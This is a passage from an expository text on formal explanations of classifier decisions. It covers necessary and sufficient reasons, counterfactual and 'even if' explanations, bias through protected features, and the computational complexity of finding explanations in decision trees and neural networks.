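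Lipton gives a more practical example, a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also cause the car to run normally, so removing one might stop the smoke only by disabling the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

(Philosophers disagree about how far this account extends. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes one camp that considers all scientific explanations contrastive and another that considers none of them genuinely so. Nothing in the theory of necessary reasons depends on who is right.)

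### Targeted explanations

Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation basic if it contrasts P with "not P" and targeted if it contrasts P with one chosen class. A targeted explanation is a minimal set of the instance's characteristics that can be changed, while the others stay fixed, to produce the chosen class. A program can find one much as it finds a basic explanation. It starts with every feature free to vary, then takes each in turn and fixes it at its actual value if the chosen class would still be possible.

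Darwiche and Ji obtain the same sets by merging all the classes except the chosen one. A targeted explanation for class c3 is then a necessary reason for the decision "not c3".

They illustrate this with a decision tree that has three classes and two features, X and Y, with two values each. The instance has x2 and y1, and its class is c2. Changing X gives c1 and changing Y gives c3, so {x2} and {y1} are both necessary reasons for c2. If we want c3 in particular, we merge c1 and c2 into a single class, "not c3". Changing X alone then leaves the instance in that class, so the only necessary reason for "not c3" is {y1}.

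A targeted explanation can also be larger than any basic one. In the outing example from the previous section, the classifier chooses the beach on a hot day with a friend who likes reading. The only necessary reason is {hot}, because any other temperature gives the cinema. Changing only the temperature or only the activity does not give the mountain. The classifier would choose the mountain if the day were mild and the friend preferred climbing, so the targeted explanation for the mountain is {hot, reading}.

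Ignatiev and colleagues note that their hitting-set theorem covers only basic explanations. In this example, the only sufficient reason for the beach is {hot}, so no minimal hitting set contains "reading". But the merged classifier is itself a classifier, so the theorem applies to it. The sufficient reasons for "not the mountain" are {hot} and {reading}, since nobody goes to the mountain on a hot day or with a reader, and their only minimal hitting set is {hot, reading}. The duality therefore holds for targeted explanations, provided we pair them with the sufficient reasons for avoiding the target.

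Merging classes also gives a guarantee against particular outcomes. Changing the temperature changes the decision to take the beach trip, but the merged class "not the mountain" survives a change to any single feature. Someone who fears one outcome may care more about ruling it out than about keeping the exact decision.

A contrastive explanation still requires someone to choose a foil. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing methods commonly use the closest alternative outcome. The paper instead uses a separate model to predict what the person receiving the explanation was thinking, which is closer to the social-science idea of a foil as the outcome someone expected.

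### Nearest counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed instance that receives a different decision. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of Alice, who earns $20,000 and would have been eligible for a loan if she had earned $35,000. Most methods, including one that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, look for the nearest such instance. Given an instance x and a distance d, they solve this problem:

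find y with class(y) ≠ class(x) such that d(x, y) is as small as possible

Darwiche and Ji consider the case where d is the Hamming distance. As we saw, the distance to a nearest counterfactual then equals the size of a shortest necessary reason. The features on which x differs from a nearest counterfactual therefore form a shortest necessary reason, and the features in each shortest necessary reason can be changed to give a nearest counterfactual.

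When features are yes/no, there is only one way to change all the characteristics in a necessary reason, so nearest counterfactuals and shortest necessary reasons match one to one. Luna has a single nearest counterfactual, in which she does not come from a rich hometown. The first-time applicant, who is otherwise identical to Luna, has five, one for each pair of characteristics that forms a necessary reason.

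When features can take more than two values, one shortest necessary reason can correspond to several nearest counterfactuals. On the hot day with a reader, {hot} corresponds to two, a mild day and a freezing one. Counterfactuals also give the new values, which the necessary reason does not. For the rejected college applicant, for example, a counterfactual can specify a high GPA and a passed essay.

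Nearest counterfactuals are also incomplete, because they leave out the longer necessary reasons. Luna's only nearest counterfactual does not show that she would be rejected if she lacked both the exam and good grades. A single nearest counterfactual is enough to calculate a decision's margin, but even a complete list may not determine which sets of features are safe.

The match also depends on using the Hamming distance. Other distances depend on how far each value moves, so the nearest counterfactual may change more features than necessary. In the earlier example of the 42-year-old with a BMI of 28, age and BMI are each a necessary reason. Suppose we count ages in whole years and BMI to one decimal place, and treat ten years as equivalent to one BMI point.

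| Change that gives a "no" | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| age 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| BMI 24.9 | 1 | 3.1 |
| age 39 and BMI 26.9 | 2 | 0.3 + 1.1 = 1.4 |

The nearest counterfactual can change two features even when a larger change to either one would be enough. The changed features always contain a necessary reason, whatever the distance, but they may also include features that are not part of it. Two small changes may be easier to make than one large one, so minimizing the number of changed features is not always more helpful.

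### Counterfactual statements

Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, treat a counterfactual as a statement of the form "if A were true, B would be true". Following the philosopher David Lewis, they count it as true if B holds in all the nearest instances where A holds. They again measure nearness by the number of features that differ, and all their features have two values.

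They prove that every necessary reason N makes this statement true:

if every characteristic in N were different, the decision would be different

The nearest instance that changes every feature in a necessary reason N is the one that changes no other features. By the definition of a necessary reason, the classifier gives that instance a different decision.

The converse is false, because a counterfactual statement can be true of characteristics that do not form a necessary reason together. In Liu and Lorini's example, a lender accepts employed applicants who are male or own property. It rejects another Alice, an employed woman who rents a flat. The lender would have accepted her if she were a man who owned property. But changing either her gender or her lack of property would have been enough, so each is a necessary reason by itself and the two together are not. A necessary reason must make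 the counterfactual statement true and be minimal. For a single characteristic, a true counterfactual statement is enough, since there is nothing to leave out.

The restriction to features with two values matters. On the freezing day with a reader, {freezing} is a necessary reason for the cinema trip. But "if it were not freezing, they would not go to the cinema" is false by Liu and Lorini's rule, because a mild day is as near as a hot one and the friends would still go on a mild day. If we apply the rule to features with any number of values, the counterfactual about N is true exactly when N is a sceptical necessary reason, because both require that every change to all the features in N and no others alters the decision. An ordinary necessary reason supports only the weaker statement that the decision might have been different.

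### Nine axioms

Amgoud and Cooper's sceptical and global definitions are part of a wider classification of counterfactual explanations. The classification starts from nine axioms, each a property that an explanation method might have. An explanation here is any set of characteristics with at most one value for each feature.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every decision has at least one explanation. |
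| Non-triviality | No explanation is empty. |
| Equivalence | Instances with the same decision have the same explanations. |
| Feasibility | An explanation contains only characteristics of the instance. |
| Coreness | An explanation contains only characteristics that every instance of the class has. |
| Sceptical validity | Changing everything in the explanation, and nothing else, always alters the decision. |
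| Novelty | An explanation contains no characteristic of the instance. |
| Strong validity | Every instance that has the characteristics in the explanation gets a different decision. |
| Weak validity | Putting the explanation's values into the instance alters the decision. |

No method can satisfy success, feasibility and sceptical validity together. Amgoud and Cooper prove this with a classifier that has two features, a, which can be 0 or 1, and b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The classifier returns 1 only when a = 0 and b = 1. The instance to explain has a = 0 and b = 0, so its class is 0. Feasibility leaves only three non-empty candidates.

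| Candidate | Possible changes | Resulting classes |
|---|---|---|
| {a = 0} | a = 1 | 0 |
| {b = 0} | b = 1 or b = 2 | 1 or 0 |
| {a = 0, b = 0} | a = 1, with b = 1 or b = 2 | 0 or 0 |

Every candidate has a change that leaves the class at 0, so none satisfies sceptical validity. The empty set fails too, because changing nothing never alters a decision. Success is therefore violated, because it requires an explanation for this instance and none exists.

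The proof needs a feature with at least three values. If every feature has two, ordinary necessary reasons satisfy all three axioms. In general, no kind of explanation can satisfy all three. Sceptical necessary reasons violate success because some decisions have none. Ordinary necessary reasons violate sceptical validity, and {b = 0} is an ordinary necessary reason here because changing b to 1 alters the class. Dropping feasibility allows explanations made of new values or, as in general necessary reasons, of several values at once.

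Another of the seven incompatible combinations that Amgoud and Cooper find is success, novelty and strong validity. If the instance in the same example has a = 1 and b = 1, the only way to reach class 1 is to set a to 0. But a = 0 does not guarantee class 1 unless b = 1, and an explanation that includes b = 1 violates novelty because the instance already has that value.

### Five types of explanation

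The axioms lead to five types of counterfactual explanation. Three of them have "sufficient" in their names, but Amgoud and Cooper use the word to mean sufficient for a different decision, whereas the sufficient reasons discussed so far are sufficient for the actual one. The last column of the table gives the explanations for the cinema trip on the freezing day with a reader.

| Type | Defining axioms | Always exists? | Cinema trip |
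|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | coreness, non-triviality | no | none |
| Sceptical necessary | feasibility, sceptical validity | no | none |
| Global sufficient | strong validity | yes | {hot} and five pairs |
| Sceptical sufficient | novelty, strong validity | no | {hot} and three pairs |
| Credulous sufficient | novelty, weak validity | yes | {hot}, {skiing} and three pairs |

Hot weather rules out the cinema whatever the friend likes, so {hot} belongs to all three sufficient types. Skiing is only a credulous reason because it changes the outing to the mountain on this freezing day, but on a mild day a skier would still go to the cinema. The global type has two more pairs than the sceptical one because it may include values that the instance already has, as in {freezing, skiing}.

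Ordinary necessary reasons are not among the five types. They satisfy success, non-triviality and feasibility, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that any method satisfying these three axioms fails the other six.

Every method that picks the nearest counterfactual gives credulous sufficient reasons, whichever distance it uses. It finds an instance with a different decision and reports the values that changed. These values are new, which satisfies novelty, and putting them into the original instance changes the decision, which satisfies weak validity. They are not guaranteed to have the same effect in any other instance.

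Amgoud and Cooper prove more generally that a method satisfies success, novelty and weak validity exactly when it ranks all possible explanations, places the credulous sufficient reasons above all others, and returns the top of the ranking. So researchers who disagree about the right distance disagree about which credulous reasons to prefer, not about what kind of explanation to give.

### Old values and new values

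Contrastive explanations appear twice in this classification. If we write them with the instance's old values, as Ignatiev and colleagues do, Amgoud and Cooper treat them as necessary reasons that lack sceptical validity. If we write them with the new values, they become credulous sufficient reasons. For the cinema trip, the old values give {freezing} and {reading}, and the new values give {hot} and {skiing}. (Amgoud and Cooper list only {hot} for this example, but {skiing} meets their definition too.)

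Both versions identify the same features, temperature and activity. They fall into different categories because feasibility requires old values and novelty requires new ones, and no non-empty set can satisfy both. Whether an explanation counts as "necessary" or "sufficient" in this scheme can therefore depend on how we write it.

Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge that a method which reports only old values is less informative. From {hot} we can see which feature to change and look up its old value in the instance, but we can't work out the new value from {freezing}. The advantage of reporting old values is that one set of them may stand for several sets of new ones. Both versions are equally good for working out which features can safely change, as long as the list covers every minimal set of features.

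### Which explanations suit people better

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to fit human preferences better than their sufficient reasons. They cite cognitive science findings that people prefer short explanations, and argue that a necessary reason is compact because it covers every possible change at once. On a hot day with a climber, the beach trip has one global necessary reason, {hot}, but eight global sufficient reasons.

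That comparison overstates the difference. Six of the eight are complete descriptions of other outings, such as {mild, reading}, and each contains one of the remaining two, {mild} and {freezing}. If we count only minimal explanations, the ratio is one to two. With yes/no features the advantage disappears, since "she comes from a rich hometown" is no shorter than "she does not come from a rich hometown". The advantage grows with the number of values a feature can take, but then more changes must all work for a sceptical necessary reason to exist. Ordinary necessary reasons exist more often, but they are compact partly because they don't specify which changes work.

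Amgoud and Cooper also cite the psychologist Ruth Byrne, who argues that people affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to achieve a better outcome. This is a reason to give the new values in an explanation, since a rejected applicant can do more with "a high GPA and a passed essay" than with "your medium GPA and failed essay".

Ignatiev and colleagues similarly suggest that users may prefer necessary reasons to sufficient reasons for the actual decision, because the necessary ones were smaller on their datasets. Both papers base their claims about preference on the length of the explanations, without testing them on users. A direct test could show people the same decision explained in each form, then ask them to choose a change that would reverse it and to identify facts that could change without reversing it. Seeing new values should help with the first task, but seeing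 only a few nearest counterfactuals could mislead people on the second. For example, someone who saw only Luna's nearest counterfactual might well conclude that she could do without both the exam and her grades.

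## "Even if" statements and decisions that depend on protected features

Counterfactuals describe changes that would have altered a decision, while "even if" statements describe changes that would have left it the same. An "even if" statement guarantees more when it covers every change to certain features than when it covers only one change to them.

### Even if, because

Darwiche and Hirth give an exact meaning to statements of the following form, for features with two values:

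the decision sticks even if not-ρ because τ

Here ρ (rho) and τ (tau) are sets of the instance's characteristics. To test the statement, we change every characteristic in ρ and work out the complete reason for the decision on the new instance. The statement is true if that complete reason is "all the characteristics in τ", which makes τ the only sufficient reason for the new decision.

Their example is an applicant called Susan, who passed the entrance exam, is applying for the first time, has good grades, comes from a rich hometown and has no work experience. The classifier is more lenient than Luna's and admits everyone who passed the exam, except first-time applicants who lack all three of good grades, work experience and a rich hometown. Susan's admission has two sufficient reasons, {exam, good grades} and {exam, rich hometown}. She would be admitted even if her grades were poor, because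 she passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown.

The statement implies that the decision survives more than the one change it mentions. Susan's actual application has every characteristic in τ, and these are enough for admission by themselves. She would therefore still be admitted after any combination of changes to her grades, her work experience and whether she has applied before. The same argument works for any true statement of this form.

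However, many true survival claims do not fit the form, because the changed instance may have several sufficient reasons. If Luna's grades were poor, {e, r, w} and {e, not-f, r} would each be enough to admit her, so neither can follow "because". Her admission survives changes to eight non-empty sets of features. If we change every feature in the set, only {e}, {e, f} and {g, w} leave a single sufficient reason. For the other five, we can replace "because" with "and one sufficient reason is". This weaker wording always works, since a decision that survives changes to a set has a sufficient reason that contains no feature from that set.

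### Semifactual explanations

Most research on "even if" explanations leaves out the "because". Researchers call these explanations semifactuals, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reports that the term has no universally accepted definition. One definition it describes is a smallest sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision however the other features change. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) defines a semifactual as an instance that receives the same decision as the original and differs from it on as many features as possible.

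Alfano and colleagues illustrate this with a company that rejects only applicants who want both a part-time job and at least $5,000 a month. It accepts someone who asks for a full-time, on-site job at a lower salary. This applicant has two semifactuals. The company would still accept them even if they asked for a remote full-time job at the higher salary, or even if they asked for a remote part-time job at the lower salary. But they can't combine these changes, because the company would reject a request for part-time work at the higher salary.

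For Luna, the definition is more misleading. The two admitted applicants who differ from her most are both first-time applicants without a rich hometown. One also lacks good grades, and the other lacks work experience. Both semifactuals therefore change r, the only feature whose change alone would get her rejected. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) state in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that semifactuals and sufficient reasons coincide when distance is the number of changed features. They do not coincide under Alfano and colleagues' definition, because Luna shares only e and g with one of these applicants and only e and w with the other, and neither pair guarantees admission.

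With numeric features, a semifactual can show how far a value can move without changing the decision. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) describes a borrower, Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and receives a loan of $20,000. He would still have been accepted if he had asked for $65,000, but not $70,000. The survival test used so far covers every possible amount, so his acceptance does not survive changes to {loan amount}. Mark therefore learns something from the semifactual that he would not learn from the survival test. But one accepted amount does not prove that every smaller change would also leave the decision the same. The animal in the first section is still classified as a dolphin if its length changes from 5 to 3, but not if it changes from 5 to 4.

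Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, apply the idea to images. Their program alters an image step by step toward another class and stops just before the decision changes. In one result, the loop of a handwritten 9 is so open that the digit looks like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9. They consider larger changes better, partly because these are more convincing.

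That persuasiveness can be a problem. According to a survey by Aryal and Keane, *Even if Explanations* (2023), semifactuals dissuade people from questioning outcomes. The college applicant from the second section, who failed both the essay and the interview, would have been rejected even with a high SAT score and GPA. Saying so is accurate, but it could easily discourage an applicant who needed only to pass the interview.

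Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, avoid this problem by explaining favourable decisions instead. A successful borrower might learn that they could halve their down-payment and still get the loan. In their user study, people whose loans were approved found semifactuals more useful than counterfactuals.

### Whether people want the "because"

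Aryal and Keane add a supporting feature to the semifactual, much as Darwiche and Hirth do. Mark would learn that he could borrow $65,000 because his credit score is fair. To find the supporting feature, their program moves in steps from the original instance to the semifactual and picks the feature whose SHAP contribution to the decision shows the strongest upward trend. This feature may not be enough for the decision by itself, so the added clause is weaker than Darwiche and Hirth's "because".

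In a test of the longer explanations, 15 people recruited online each read 32 loan scenarios, half of them acceptances and half rejections. For each scenario, they saw the semifactual with and without the supporting feature and chose the version they thought would be more useful to the customer. They chose the longer version 69% of the time for acceptances and 80% for rejections.

The percentages for each outcome come from 240 choices made by only 15 people, so the sample is smaller than it looks. People may have preferred the longer version simply because it contained more information. The study did not include an equally long explanation with an unhelpful extra clause, and it did not test whether anyone understood the decisions better.

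### Alterfactual explanations

*Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposed explanations, called alterfactuals, that change only irrelevant features and change them as much as possible. The altered instance must receive the same decision and stay at the same distance from the decision boundary, where the decision would change. A semifactual usually moves closer to that boundary. An example of an alterfactual is "no matter what your skin colour is, the decision would not change".

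The claim that a decision holds "no matter what" value a feature takes covers every value, so one altered instance cannot establish it if the feature has more than two values. The programs that generate alterfactuals also make mistakes. In *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), 96.2% of the generated images kept the original decision. The paper acknowledges that staying at the same distance from the decision boundary does not guarantee that only irrelevant features changed.

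Both papers report user studies with four groups, which saw either no explanations, only counterfactuals, only alterfactuals, or both kinds. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions in eight cases and judged which features mattered. The table gives the significant advantages of alterfactuals as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations.

| | 2022 study | 2024 study |
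|---|---|---|
| Participants | 113 online workers | 131 people aged 18 to 29, recruited at a university |
| Classifier | invented rules for detecting forged documents | neural network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers |
| Predicting decisions | no significant difference | 0.79 over no explanation, 0.51 over counterfactuals |
| Judging which features matter | 0.82 over no explanation, 0.89 over counterfactuals | no significant difference |

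The two studies found benefits on opposite tasks. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew which features distinguish boots from sneakers, so explanations would add little on that task. The large effects in the 2022 study are also less reliable than they appear. The researchers moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so group assignment was no longer random. Their satisfaction analysis implies that only 45 people remained in the other three groups. Most of the benefit was on parchment colour, which mattered for some documents and not for others. The groups did not differ significantly on the year of creation, the one feature that never mattered.

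Alterfactuals may well help people understand a classifier, but these studies do not show which kind of understanding improves. People were not significantly more satisfied with alterfactuals than with counterfactuals in either study.

### Biased decisions

Susan's "even if" statement also shows that the classifier's decisions can depend on an applicant's hometown. With poor grades, she would still have been admitted, but only because of her exam result and her rich hometown. If she had poor grades and did not come from a rich hometown, the classifier would have rejected her. This is a problem if an applicant's hometown should not affect admission.

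Protected features are those that should not affect a decision, such as gender or ethnicity. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it. A biased decision can favour the applicant. Luna's admission, for example, is biased if hometown is protected, because {r} is one of the necessary reasons for it.

As the first section showed, a decision survives changes to a set of features exactly when some sufficient reason for it contains none of those features. A decision is therefore biased if and only if every sufficient reason for it contains a protected feature.

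The survival criterion implies that a decision is biased if and only if some necessary reason for it contains only protected features.

Another of their classifiers admits applicants who satisfy this formula:

G and (E or M or R)

To be admitted, an applicant needs good grades (G) and at least one of three other characteristics: passing the exam (E), being male (M) or coming from a rich hometown (R). Gender and hometown are protected. Bob has good grades, is male and comes from a rich hometown, but he failed the exam. The classifier admits him, and this decision has two sufficient reasons, {G, M} and {G, R}.

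| Change to Bob's application | Decision |
|---|---|
| gender only | admitted, through R |
| hometown only | admitted, through M |
| both | rejected |

Bob's admission survives changing M alone or R alone, but not changing both. An auditor who changed one protected feature at a time would therefore find nothing wrong. The decision is biased because both sufficient reasons contain a protected feature, even though they don't share one. His necessary reasons, {G} and {M, R}, show the bias directly, since the second contains only protected features.

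### Biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is biased. In Bassan and colleagues' terms, a classifier is unbiased exactly when its unprotected features form a global sufficient reason, meaning they determine the decision on every instance.

An unbiased decision can prove that the classifier is biased. Lisa has good grades (G), passed the exam (E) and comes from a rich hometown (R). The same classifier admits her for two sufficient reasons, {G, E} and {G, R}. The first contains no protected feature, so her admission is unbiased and would stand even if her gender and hometown changed. But the second contains R, which is protected, so the classifier must make a biased decision about someone else.

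To find such a person, we remove R from {G, R}. Good grades alone do not guarantee admission, so the classifier must reject some applicant who has them. One such applicant is Nancy, a woman who has good grades but failed the exam and does not come from a rich hometown. If she came from a rich hometown but were otherwise the same, she would have both G and R, and the classifier would have to admit her. Darwiche and Hirth call this second applicant Heather. Nancy and Heather differ only in a protected feature and receive different decisions, so both decisions are biased.

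The argument works for any sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. Conversely, every sufficient reason for a biased decision contains one. A classifier is therefore biased if and only if some sufficient reason for one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

A decision's sufficient and necessary reasons contain the same features, so we can apply both tests to the necessary reasons. For Lisa, these are {G} and {E, R}. The second contains a protected feature, so the classifier is biased. But {E, R} does not make Lisa's admission biased, because it also contains the exam.

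A classifier can be biased even if the reasons for one of its decisions include no protected features. For example, this classifier rejects applicants who passed the exam but lack good grades, and the only sufficient reason for those rejections is {not-G}. An auditor who saw only these decisions would find no evidence of bias.

### Features that stand in for protected ones

One objection to this definition is that a classifier can discriminate without using a protected feature, by using a closely related one. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two ethnic groups, approves applicants who live in the north of the city and rejects the rest. If 90 applicants from the first group live there and 10 from the second, the approval rates are 90% and 10%. Every decision survives a change to ethnicity, because the only sufficient reason is where the applicant lives. If ethnicity is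 the only protected feature, the classifier is therefore unbiased by this definition.

Showing that skin colour is irrelevant to a decision establishes only that the decision would stay the same if the recorded skin colour changed and every other feature stayed fixed. Those other features may depend on skin colour, or on how other people have responded to it. Mertes and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they argue that showing skin colour to be irrelevant establishes fairness with respect to it.

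Given a list of protected features, the criterion determines whether a decision depends on them, and when it does, a pair of instances proves it. The list itself has to be chosen by other means. Darwiche and Hirth include zip code among their examples of protected features, and if the applicant's address were protected, all 200 of the lender's decisions would be biased.

Adding every related feature to the list does not always work, though. Income and education may also be related to ethnicity, and a lender may have legitimate reasons to consider them. Features that reveal little about ethnicity separately may also predict it well together. The test becomes harder to pass as the list grows, and if the list includes every feature, only a classifier that gives everyone the same decision counts as unbiased.

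## How hard necessary reasons are to compute

We could work out all of Luna's reasons by hand because her classifier has only 32 possible instances. A lender's classifier may have hundreds of features, and the work then depends on the classifier and on the question. There are five different tasks:

- checking whether a decision survives changes to a given set
- checking whether a given set is a necessary reason
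- finding one necessary reason
- finding a shortest one
- listing them all

### What one changed instance can prove

One changed instance is enough to disprove a false survival claim. To show that Luna's admission does not survive changes to {e, g}, we run the classifier once, on an applicant who lacks the exam and good grades but is otherwise like her. A true survival claim may have no such short proof, because it covers every possible change. If S contains 50 yes/no features, there are about 10^15 instances to check, which would take more than 35 years at a million per second.

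NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. Co-NP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. A change to S that alters the decision is such a proof, so "Can changes to S alter the decision?" is in NP and "Does the decision survive changes to S?" is in co-NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, and nobody knows a method that solves such a problem in polynomial time on every input. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that checking whether a given set of an instance's features guarantees a neural network's decision is co-NP-complete. This is the same as checking whether the decision survives changes to all the other features.

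These results concern the worst case. In practice, programs pass each question to a solver, and we can measure the work by counting the calls. Marques-Silva reports that modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, and argues that problems like these are hardly ever intractable in practice. The evidence supports him for classifiers built from trees but is much weaker for neural networks. He acknowledges that existing methods are too slow for large models of a few kinds of classifier.

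### Finding one necessary reason

The usual method is a deletion procedure. We start with a set of features whose change can alter the decision, such as the set of all features. For each feature in turn, we use the solver to check whether changes to the rest of the current set can still alter the decision. If they can, we drop the feature, and otherwise we keep it. The procedure runs as follows for Luna, starting with all five features and testing r first.

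| Feature tested | Rest of the current set | Can changing the rest get Luna rejected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | {e, f, g, w} | yes | drop r |
| e | {f, g, w} | yes | drop e |
| f | {g, w} | no | keep f |
| g | {f, w} | no | keep g |
| w | {f, g} | no | keep w |

The result is the necessary reason {not-f, g, w}. Finding it takes one solver call for each of the five features in the starting set. One pass is enough because the current set only shrinks. We kept f because the set without it was safe to change, and every smaller set without f is safe too, so we don't need to test f again.

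The result depends on the order in which we test the features. If we test r last, the procedure drops the other four features and returns {r}. The procedure always finds a minimal set, but not necessarily a shortest one.

We can also save calls by using the instance the solver returns with each "yes". If it differs from Luna only on e and g, we can drop every other feature at once. Any known instance from another class gives a smaller starting set in the same way.

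To check a proposed necessary reason N, we test whether changing features in N can alter the decision. Then, for each feature in N, we test whether the decision survives any change to the other features in N. This takes one more call than N has features, so checking {not-f, g, w} takes four calls.

### Sceptical reasons and the cost of minimality

A sceptical necessary reason does not have to be minimal, which can make it much easier to check. Amgoud and Cooper prove that with yes/no features we need to run the classifier only once, because there is only one way to change every feature in the set.

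With more values per feature, the check becomes co-NP-complete. The proof uses features with the values 0, 1 and 2, and an instance in which every feature is 2, so changing every feature leaves only 0s and 1s. It uses a classifier whose decision changes exactly when these new values make a given formula true. The set of all features is then a sceptical necessary reason exactly when the formula is true for every combination of 0s and 1s, and testing that is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

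Finding a sceptical necessary reason is NP-hard even with yes/no features. Suppose a classifier returns yes only when a switch feature is on and a given formula is true, and the instance has every feature off. Any sceptical necessary reason for its "no" would show how to make the formula true. Finding an ordinary necessary reason is also NP-hard, since with yes/no features all necessary reasons are sceptical.

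Finding a minimal set is still hard when we know an instance from another class, as we usually do because the training data contain several classes. Suppose the classifier also returns yes when every feature is on. Switching every feature on then changes the decision. The set of all features is minimal only if no smaller change gives a yes, meaning that no other combination makes the formula true. Checking minimality is therefore as hard as showing that a formula can never be true.

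Amgoud and Cooper use this second classifier to prove that checking a shortest explanation is co-NP-complete. They also state that contrastive explanations are easy to check, but their proof covers only whether the decision changes, not whether the set is minimal. As the example shows, the second result does not hold for minimal sets.

### Finding a shortest reason

A shortest reason can be hard to find even when the deletion procedure is fast. For example, suppose a classifier labels a museum "covered" if every corridor has a guard in at least one of the two rooms it connects. The museum currently has no guards, so it is not covered. A necessary reason for this decision is a minimal set of rooms where placing guards would cover the museum.

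Adding guards never leaves a corridor uncovered, so we can check a set of rooms by putting guards in all of them and running the classifier once. The deletion procedure therefore needs no solver. But if a central hall has corridors to ten other rooms, the procedure may return those ten rooms even though the hall alone is enough. Finding the smallest number of guards for an arbitrary museum is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

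*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* uses vertex cover to prove that it is hard to find the smallest change to the features that changes a neural network's decision. The paper compares three kinds of classifier with yes/no features. In the table, a decision graph is like a decision tree, except that its branches can rejoin and each feature is tested at most once on any route.

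| Task | Decision graph | Perceptron | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do k or fewer characteristics guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ2p-complete |
| Do these particular characteristics guarantee it? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |

In a perceptron, changing a feature moves the weighted sum by a fixed amount. To find a shortest necessary reason, we start with the changes that move the sum furthest toward the threshold and stop when the sum crosses it. The five-person vote works this way, with every yes vote counting equally.

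For neural networks, shortest sufficient reasons are harder to compute than shortest necessary ones. To find a shortest necessary reason, a program can search at once for a small set of features and a change to them that alters the decision. A shortest sufficient reason is a small set of features that preserves the decision however the other features change, so the program must run a separate search to check each candidate set. Problems of this second kind belong to the class Σ2p, and Σ2p-complete problems are thought to remain hard even for a program that gets instant answers to NP questions.

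When no faster method is available, Marques-Silva recommends a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies as many optional constraints as possible. If we require a different decision and make the instance's characteristics optional, the characteristics that the solver leaves unsatisfied form a shortest necessary reason.

Short reasons can also make the search easier. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) finds that most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general, but some have efficient algorithms when the explanations are small or the models are simple in particular ways.

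### Decision trees

All five tasks are easy for a decision tree. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* shows how to list every necessary reason in polynomial time when the features are yes/no. For each leaf with a different class, we collect the set of the instance's characteristics that conflict with the path to that leaf. We then delete any set that contains another. The remaining sets are the necessary reasons, because the decision changes only if the instance reaches one of those leaves, which requires changing every characteristic that conflicts with the path.

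The paper's example is a decision tree that recognizes Cattleya orchids. The instance is an orchid with fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, meaning each new shoot grows from the base of the last. The tree classifies it as a Cattleya. Seven of the tree's leaf nodes are labeled as not Cattleya.

| Route to a "not Cattleya" leaf | Characteristics that must change |
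|---|---|
| not fragrant, more leaves | {fragrant, one or two leaves} |
| not fragrant, one or two leaves, small flowers | {fragrant, large flowers} |
| not fragrant, one or two leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | {fragrant, sympodial} |
| fragrant, more leaves, small flowers, not sympodial | {one or two leaves, large flowers, sympodial} |
| fragrant, more leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | {one or two leaves, sympodial} |
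| fragrant, one or two leaves, small flowers, not sympodial | {large flowers, sympodial} |
| fragrant, one or two leaves, large flowers, not sympodial | {sympodial} |

The last row makes the four rows above it redundant, since they all contain "sympodial". The three necessary reasons are therefore {sympodial}, {fragrant, one or two leaves} and {fragrant, large flowers}. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves labelled with other classes, even when features have many values or there are more than two classes.

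Sufficient reasons have no such limit. The following table gives the median number of reasons per decision in some of the paper's experiments.

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree (average) | Necessary reasons | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1,230 | 13 | 16 |
| Recidivism | 13,829 | 54 | 10,387 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 540 | 61 | 7.4 million |
| Lending | 2,610 | 157 | 459 trillion |

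The 157 necessary reasons for a lending decision contain the same information as the 459 trillion sufficient ones, and a program can list the necessary reasons directly. This is a strong argument for using necessary reasons when an auditor wants to know which features are safe to change.

A single sufficient reason is easy to find in a decision tree, but finding a shortest one is NP-hard. In practice, though, a solver found all the shortest sufficient reasons in a median time of under a second on all but two of the 90 datasets. The exceptions to finding them all were a few instances with more than 10,000 shortest reasons, where the program stopped at 10,000.

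### Decision graphs and circuits

In a decision graph, many routes can lead to the same leaf, so going through the routes one by one can take too long. Darwiche and Ji instead turn the graph directly into the complete reason, using two rules:

- A leaf with the instance's class becomes "true", and every other leaf becomes "false".
- At a node that tests a feature, we take the formula for each branch. If the instance's value leads down a different branch, we add "or" and that value. We then join the results with "and".

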